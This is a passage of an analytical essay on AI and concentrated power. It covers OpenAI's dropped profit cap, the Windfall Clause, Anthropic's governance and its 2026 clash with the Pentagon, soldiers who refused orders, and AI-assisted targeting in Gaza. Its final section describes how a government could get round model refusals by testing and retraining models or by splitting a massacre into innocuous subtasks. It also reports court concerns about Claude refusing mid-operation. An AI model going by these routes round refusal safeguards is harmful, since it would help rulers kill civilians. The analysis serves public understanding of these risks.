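Repression would also become easier and less risky. If machines did the surveillance and arrests, a ruler would not have to worry about an ambitious police chief, and even a slight benefit could make repression seem worthwhile. An almost perfectly secure ruler might still ban public criticism as a precaution. The security argument therefore rules out massacres more convincingly than censorship, since a massacre is a drastic measure against people who pose no threat.

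A secure ruler can also cause mass death without meaning to. Mao was the undisputed leader of China when he began the Great Leap Forward in 1958, a campaign to industrialise the countryside and collectivise farming. Officials exaggerated the harvests, and the state took grain that the peasants needed to live. When his defence minister criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued. Tens of millions starved. Better information might have prevented part of this disaster, but Mao did receive some warnings and treated them as personal attacks.

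Abundance is a separate reason for hope, because whoever held power could eventually support everyone at very little cost. 80,000 Hours also considers that the winners might be better than average, for instance if someone took power reluctantly to stop a reckless race to build unsafe AI. Such people may exist, but many coup leaders have claimed to be saving their country, and sincerity might not make a leader any easier to remove.

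Hadshar co-wrote the study of coups and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so she has more reason than most to take the danger seriously. But she wrote in a forum discussion that she did not centrally expect power concentration to lead to everyone dying. She thought it more likely that Earth would become something like a nature reserve for humans than that people would share the resources of space fairly. She gave no probability, and "everyone dying" is a much more extreme outcome than mass killing or neglect.

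In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she is more pessimistic about people outside the richest states. She expects efforts at redistribution, but because rich countries give so little today, she fears they may look after their own citizens while people in poor countries starve. If she is right, hundreds of millions of people could die even if those who control AI are seen as generous at home.

### Are the powerful selfish or domineering?

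Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), disagreed about what a small group that seized power with AI would want from the people it ruled. The paper itself addresses a different subject, which is when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more if it succeeds. By that measure alone, building it at once would be better than never building it unless the chance of a fatal catastrophe exceeded 97%.

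One reader objected that the comparison leaves out inescapable servitude, which would be worse than death. If powerful people made the AI obey only them, everyone else could end up trapped this way, and very long lives would make it worse. If a year of servitude were as bad as a year of the good life is good, a 49% chance of servitude would cancel the whole benefit, even with no risk of being killed.

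Another reader doubted that servitude was likely, because nobody needs servants when machines do everything better. This reader thought the outcome depends on whether the powerful are sadistic or "merely mostly selfish", because selfish people are happy to help the poor when it costs them almost nothing or brings them public recognition, such as a building named after them.

The critic of Bostrom's paper answered that the powerful want to feel socially dominant, which has little to do with economics. As a child, the critic found it ugly to be waited on in a restaurant because the service seemed partly a display of rank. Kings who made their subjects call them "Your Majesty" wanted the same thing on a larger scale.

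The defender of the selfishness view asked for a concrete description of what would happen to people. The defender imagined a company head ruling as god-emperor, with everyone given luxury and endless life and brainwashed to be grateful. That would be far from ideal, but perhaps better than a world with death and suffering. The critic suggested that rulers might make people fight wars for show, breed them selectively, sell them to other rulers or alter their minds to make them willing servants. The critic did not predict any of these in particular, but thought that absolute power over other people was bound to end badly.

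A third participant asked how much misery rulers would create just to enjoy the contrast with their own lives. If robots could give everyone plenty, keeping people poor would take deliberate effort, and a ruler who did so would be hard to distinguish from a sadist. The participant thought nobody could predict the result, because it depends on the character of whoever ends up with the technology.

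The critic is probably right that many powerful people enjoy rank for its own sake. But most of the examples are of rulers who wanted deference, which well-fed subjects can give. A domineering ruler differs from a merely selfish one mainly when somebody refuses to defer. Even with nothing to fear, a domineering ruler may feel obliged to punish an insult that a selfish one could ignore, and perhaps to punish the offender's family or town as well. This violence could continue long after the ruler was secure, though it would probably fall on the defiant rather than on whole populations.

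Deferring to rulers doesn't guarantee that people get fed, either. North Korea's rulers demanded public displays of gratitude throughout the famine of the 1990s, which killed hundreds of thousands of people by even the lowest serious estimates. But they were also spending heavily on an army they thought they needed, and a group that securely controlled AI would have less reason to choose weapons over food.

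A participant in another forum discussion feared that cheap brain implants would let a sadist enslave people mentally and use them to capture more. The same technology could make violence unnecessary for a ruler who only wanted obedience, because nobody would still want to disobey. But his subjects would be safe from massacre only as long as he wanted to keep them, and they would be unable to object if he changed his mind.

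## OpenAI's profit cap and other promises to share the gains

Some of the people best placed to control transformative AI have promised to limit what they earn from it. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and dropped the cap in 2025. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, though they keep a majority of the shareholder votes. These promises involve enough money to be some evidence of what company heads want, even though people at both companies still have to obey the law.

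### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. In announcing it, OpenAI (2019) promised to cap returns to investors and employees, with the nonprofit owning everything above the cap. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times what they had put in.

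TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap at $1 billion. If it brought in $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. The cap cost investors nothing unless OpenAI succeeded on a scale that hardly any company ever has. OpenAI said that if it achieved its mission, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors.

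The promise was looser than the label "capped-profit company" suggests. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and reserved the right to change the structure as the world changed. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would pass 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty. An investment still below its cap would have to grow by more than 20% a year to reach it.

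### What replaced the cap

In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalised, changing who had what claim on the company. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold ordinary shares that rise in value with the company, without a cap. At the closing, the foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion.

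The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would take growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI describes the extra shares as "significant" but gives no number.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caps entitled investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion, and the nonprofit received money only after they had received all of it. The table leaves out the warrant and assumes the foundation's stake stays at 26%, although issuing new shares would normally shrink it.

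| Total the company ever pays to its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The foundation is better off with shares than with the cap if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary giant company, but the cap would have given it far more if OpenAI comes to own a large part of an automated economy. OpenAI designed the cap for that second outcome, and the recapitalisation gave up most of the sharing that would have followed from it.

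### Why OpenAI dropped it

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. The foundation plans to start with $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. That is a very large sum for a charity, and the old structure might have paid nothing for decades. OpenAI also says it needed ordinary shares to raise capital and keep its staff.

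Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that Sam Altman gave another reason in May 2025, writing that the cap had made sense when it looked as if a single AGI effort might dominate. His argument is partly reasonable, since competition may keep any one company's profits down. But then the cap would never have applied, and investors would have had little reason to mind it. They evidently cared about the terms, since Obsolete also reports that those in the last two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not shed the nonprofit's controls by certain deadlines.

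Some early investors may have been close to the limit on their returns. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, a first-round stake would have grown a hundredfold on paper by the time the company was worth $300 billion, or somewhat later allowing for dilution by new shares. The recapitalisation valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. So the company promised to limit returns when investors were far from reaching the limit, and removed it around the time it might have started to reduce their payouts. Greed would explain this, but so would a sincere belief that OpenAI could not keep up with its rivals if it offered investors worse terms than they did.

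### Objections and conditions

Critics objected to both the price the nonprofit would get for giving up control and the control it would keep. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The company had at first planned to take control away from the nonprofit altogether. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Markup (2025) that the nonprofit should receive at least another $30 billion for giving up control. When OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business.

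The nonprofit's board did try to use its control once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. Weissman is right that formal control achieved little. The board lost because the employees could walk out, and they would no longer have that power if AI did their work.

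The recapitalisation needed the consent, or at least the silence, of two attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out what OpenAI agreed to:

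- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.
- The company gives the foundation the research, models and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

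The agreement with California specifies in some detail who makes decisions, but it doesn't require the company or the foundation to pay out any particular amount. It also lets the foundation's board give up its special voting shares. The attorney general would get advance notice but has no explicit veto. At first, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they mostly supervised themselves. OpenAI promised to move one more of them off the company's board within a year. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics still saw many gaps in the deal.

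### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of stealing a charity. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the recapitalisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports OpenAI's lawyers' reply that nobody had made a binding agreement for it to remain purely a nonprofit, and that advanced AI costs too much for a nonprofit to develop.

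On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found after less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they reached that conclusion, so neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. The latest detailed account, a Chinese-language review on the legal site Mondaq, describes the case after mid-August. Musk had announced an appeal but had not filed it, because the judge had not yet issued the separate final judgment he needed. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute.

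Musk's defense of the charity is awkward because he once sought control of OpenAI himself. According to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he proposed in early 2018 to take a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused.

### The Windfall Clause

A company could also bind itself by contract. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI firms sign a pledge to give away part of their profits if these became enormous relative to the world economy. The share given away would rise with the firm's profits as a percentage of world output, much as income tax rates rise with income. The table applies the proposal's illustrative schedule to a firm with an annual profit of $2.4 trillion, which is 2% of today's world output of about $120 trillion.

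| Profit as a share of world output | In today's dollars | Rate on this part | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Over 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The firm would owe about $251 billion, or 10% of its profit. Divided equally, that comes to $31 a year for each person on Earth, too little to live on. In an economy a hundred times as large, a firm whose profits were 10% of world output would owe about $217 trillion, enough to pay everyone $20,000 a year with money left over. The clause could therefore support people in a very rich future, but it would do little for those who lost their jobs before then.

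The payment's size depends on profits, not on how many people are alive to receive it, so the clause would not create the financial motive for killing that Esteban and colleagues describe. The same is true of the foundation's shares in OpenAI.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought firms might sign early because a windfall looks unlikely in advance, so the promise has a low expected cost and earns goodwill with governments and staff. If the windfall came, though, the firm would owe a lot and could try to split itself up to owe less. One firm with profits of 9% of world output would owe about $1.9 trillion on today's figures, while ten firms with 0.9% each would together owe less than $100 billion. A well-drafted contract could treat related companies as one, but it could not do much about ten real competitors or a firm strong enough to ignore the court.

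No AI company is known to have adopted the clause, although for now it would cost them nothing. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17 billion. Even if Anthropic kept up that pace for a year and had no costs, its profit would be $68 billion, far below the $120 billion at which payments begin. Immediate expense therefore can't explain the companies' reluctance, though investors might pay less for shares that came with such a promise.

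### Anthropic's votes and its founders' pledges

Seven people, most of them from OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021. It has never capped its investors' returns. It is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over this duty. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) concludes that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room".

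Two bodies share control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Neither body's special shares carry any right to profits, so Anthropic has no counterpart to the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake.

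IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if the number of founders at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days, the special share lapses 450 days later. Until then, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders will largely run Anthropic and can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Zvi also thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body rather than one concerned with AI safety.

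At Anthropic, sharing the gains is left to individuals. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions, which the company would match. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, including some options. At the closing price on the first day of trading, the seven founders' holdings were worth about $165 billion in total. 80% of that is $132 billion, about as much as the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth at the recapitalisation.

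If the founders keep this pledge, it will be one of the largest gifts in history, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they care only about their own consumption. But as far as outsiders know, it is a moral commitment that no court would enforce. It also covers only about 8% of the company. The founders choose the recipients, so people who lost their jobs to Anthropic's models would have no claim on any of it.

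### What the companies are worth

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and the next day it opened at around $2 trillion and closed at about $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year and a total loss of $80.7 billion, nearly all of which is an accounting effect of the company's rising value.

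OpenAI's value is harder to estimate. The Free Press Journal put it at $852 billion in May 2026, but that was a private valuation, which changes only when investors put in new money. OpenAI's value has probably risen since. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* says that Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter while OpenAI's losses grew.

These valuations depend on profits that neither company has yet earned. Investors who value a business with $68 billion in annualised revenue at $1.75 trillion expect it to grow enormously and pass the profits on to shareholders. A new promise to give those profits away would cost these investors a great deal, so it would be harder to introduce now than in 2019.

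### Giving up money and keeping control

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have been more willing to give up money than power. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but he fought hard to return when the board dismissed him. Anthropic's founders promised to give away most of their fortunes and created a type of share that carries only voting rights. Musk left OpenAI after failing to get control of it.

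Founders who believe in a mission have a respectable reason to want these voting rights, because they need votes to defend it against shareholders who want quicker profits. When Anthropic listed, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". Zvi, however, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. Somebody who wanted power for its own sake would have asked for the same voting rights, so we can't infer the holders' motives from the arrangement.

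This is mixed evidence for the wealth-concentration hypothesis. People who give away 80% of a fortune would presumably not let others starve to save 1.4% of world output. But the hypothesis is about controllers who want wealth, and these founders seem to care more about who makes the decisions. A controller with that priority might share generously with people who accept the arrangement and much less with anyone who tries to change it.

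All of them have acted under heavy outside pressure so far. According to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and it has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Both companies compete for researchers who can leave for a rival, and their staff and governments have also fought over military uses of AI. Competition for capital helped end OpenAI's profit cap, while pressure from the attorneys general helped keep the nonprofit in charge. The attorneys general had this influence because OpenAI wanted their approval and would otherwise have had to fight them in court, but a company that also controlled the police would not have needed their approval.

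## Refusing orders to kill: soldiers in 1989 and 1991, AI suppliers in 2026

Even rulers who could ignore the courts have needed other people to do their killing. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers of the genocide relied on soldiers, militias and ordinary villagers to murder at least half a million Tutsi. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part, about one for every two or three victims. With only a few hundred helpers, the organisers could not have killed nearly as many.

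Willing killers have not been hard to find, though. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men, most of them middle-aged. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen men stepped forward. Others dropped out during the day, but the rest shot about 1,500 people. The men who refused faced no serious punishment, but they saved no one, because others were ready to take their place.

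### Beijing and Moscow

In May 1989, while student protesters occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing, China's leaders decided to impose martial law. On 18 May they told Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, to send his troops into the city. He refused to lead them. In footage of his court-martial that leaked in 2025, he said that such a decision needed wider discussion and that he did not want to go down in history as a criminal. The Communist Party expelled him, and he spent years in prison.

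His army went to Beijing under another commander. The first attempt to enter the city failed because crowds surrounded the trucks and the soldiers had no orders to shoot. The leadership then took two weeks to assemble roughly 200,000 troops from several parts of the country. The troops advanced with live ammunition on the night of 3 June, and soldiers of the 38th fired on crowds at Muxidi, west of the square, where some of the worst killing took place. By some accounts, a division commander in another army claimed his radio had failed and kept his men outside the city. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand.

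In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent about 4,000 soldiers with tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, organised resistance from the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it. The plotters planned to storm the building early on 21 August, with the KGB's special forces unit, Alpha, in the lead. Officers who scouted the site warned that an assault would kill a great many people. Alpha's men said they would not go in, several army generals stalled, and the assault did not take place. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. In the morning the defence minister withdrew the troops.

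Most accounts of Alpha's refusal come from officers who described it after Yeltsin had won, when they had good reason to exaggerate their defiance. Witnesses also disagree about whether anyone gave a final order to attack. In January 1991, Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, where Soviet forces killed more than a dozen civilians. Leaders in Moscow then denied responsibility, which probably made Alpha's officers less willing to carry out a similar attack for the plotters.

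Xu risked at least as much as the men of Alpha did, so courage doesn't explain why his refusal failed and theirs worked. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, had firm control of the army, time to prepare and far more units than he needed. The Soviet plotters had three days and depended on a handful of specialist units, and no plotter wanted to take responsibility for a massacre. Soldiers in Moscow could also side with Yeltsin, the elected president, and feel that they were upholding the law. But in October 1993, during a conflict with parliament, Yeltsin ordered the army to attack the same building. After some hesitation, the army shelled it with tanks. By the official count, about 150 people died in the fighting in Moscow.

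Xu and Alpha could refuse because their leaders had to ask them. If machines did the fighting, leaders would instead depend on whoever builds the AI. In 2026, one such company refused something the US government wanted.

### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin reviewed the relationship in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control. The department accepted these terms for about two years, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance,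 and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, given how grave a mistake could be. The company believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also said that giving up these limits would betray its founders' purpose in creating it. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

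The Pentagon denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set the limits. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said the company had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception. A commander in the middle of a battle would understandably find that unacceptable.

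However, "all lawful uses" gives less protection than it seems to, because no American law bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change it. A company that agrees to all lawful uses therefore lets the government set the limits and later remove them.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were at odds, since one implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the other that the military needed it. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to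 stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. He formally signed the designation on 3 March, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic prohibited only a small part of what a military can do with AI, so its position was very different from a soldier's refusal to take part in a war. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article, cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon also used the company's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report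 cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because Hegseth had used two different laws. In March Lin suspended the measures challenged in California, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk as defined by the law in her case. The government had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic also could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms.

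The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The majority therefore did not need to find hostile intent, and considered what the company did regardless of its reasons. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions.

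Their main worry was that Claude itself might refuse. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had given both kinds of evidence much less weight. The refusals she examined came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. When an executive's remark about a different military operation caused alarm, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that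 the company did not object.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malicious intent too. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Both rulings were in force in late November 2026. Lin's injunction blocked the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably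 agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two Lin found Anthropic had insisted on.

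### What other developers accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The published terms allowed all lawful purposes. They ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and they prohibited using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also planned to run the models on its own cloud and keep its safeguards. Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. On autonomous weapons, at least, OpenAI accepted a limit that the Pentagon could loosen by changing its policy. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, according to press reports.

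Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their companies' more accommodating approach and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). AI companies still need such people, who could refuse to build a weapon even after their employer had agreed to build it.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

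Israel's war in Gaza shows that a human decision can matter little even when the law and the military both require one. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system, Lavender, that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. According to the sources, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases and, early in the war, allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Another system alerted officers when a marked man came home, where his family might be.

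The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and did not produce a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders judged whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

The *New York Times* confirmed part of this account in December 2024, reporting that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike and that officers had often relied on a quickly expanded list of targets. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had continued to obey the law. No independent investigator has published an examination of Lavender, so the 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the 10% error rate still depend on anonymous sources. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000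 deaths in the war, and nobody outside the military can say how many of them followed an AI recommendation.

If the officers' account is right, soldiers approved every strike, but hardly any of them acted as a check. An officer who has 20 seconds to review a name on a screen has little chance to notice a reason to refuse. Such a system would be compatible with Parnell's assurance that the Pentagon doesn't want weapons that operate "without human involvement". AI supplied more targets than people could have found or properly checked, but it does not explain the killing by itself, because commanders set the permissive rules about civilian deaths.

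A supplier did withdraw from another part of this war. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* and its partners revealed that military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could do this because the data was on its own machines, whereas Anthropic cannot switch off a model that the Pentagon has installed. But *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data before the cut-off and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

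### Talks on autonomous weapons

An international ban on autonomous weapons would bind governments regardless of what their suppliers were willing to sell. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The drafts would prohibit some systems and require human judgement and control over others. No treaty specifically restricting autonomous weapons is in force.

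The Convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Most countries want to go further. In a UN General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia were among the five that voted against. A treaty without the leading military powers might still create some stigma, as the ban on landmines did, but it would not bind the states most likely to automate their armies first. Even if those states signed, compliance would be hard to verify, because a software update could remove a drone's need for human approval. A treaty would also offer little protection against a ruler who had seized power illegally and was prepared to break it.

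### Can a supplier or a model refuse as soldiers have?

A supplier has to refuse much earlier than a soldier does. Alpha's officers could see the crowd they would have to kill, and the plotters had only hours to find someone else. Anthropic refused in general terms, months or years before anyone might have ordered a massacre. If it had agreed, it could not have stopped an unlawful operation or even known about it. The Pentagon had time to phase out Claude and could turn to OpenAI the same day. Anthropic's refusal was closer to Xu's than to Alpha's because the government could replace the company.

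The refusal still had some value, because the public learned that the Pentagon wanted these limits removed, officials had to state on record that they didn't want the prohibited uses, and the dispute went before judges. A refusal would matter more if the supplier's AI were far better than anyone else's, but a government would then have a stronger reason to compel the company. Hegseth had already mentioned a law that he thought would let him do so. Anthropic survived the punishment, though a smaller company might have given in. Anthropic told the court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but its share sale in November still succeeded.

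A model trained to refuse comes closer to replacing the soldier, because it would be present whenever someone gave an order. It would not fear prison, and all its copies would refuse together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler needs two army units for a massacre and can ask ten, each with an independent 50% chance of refusing. The ruler will find two willing units about 99% of the time. If a single model controlled all the weapons and had the same 50% chance of refusing, the massacre would go ahead only half the time. But if the ruler could choose among five such models from different suppliers, at least one would obey about 97% of the time.

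The ruler could also test the models first. Xu's superiors did not find out that he would refuse until they gave him the order. A government can give a model thousands of simulated orders, reject it if it refuses, and have it retrained. According to Lin, the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before using it. Copies of a model might also help with a massacre without any of them having enough information to recognise it. One could sort names, another could plan routes and a third could steer drones.

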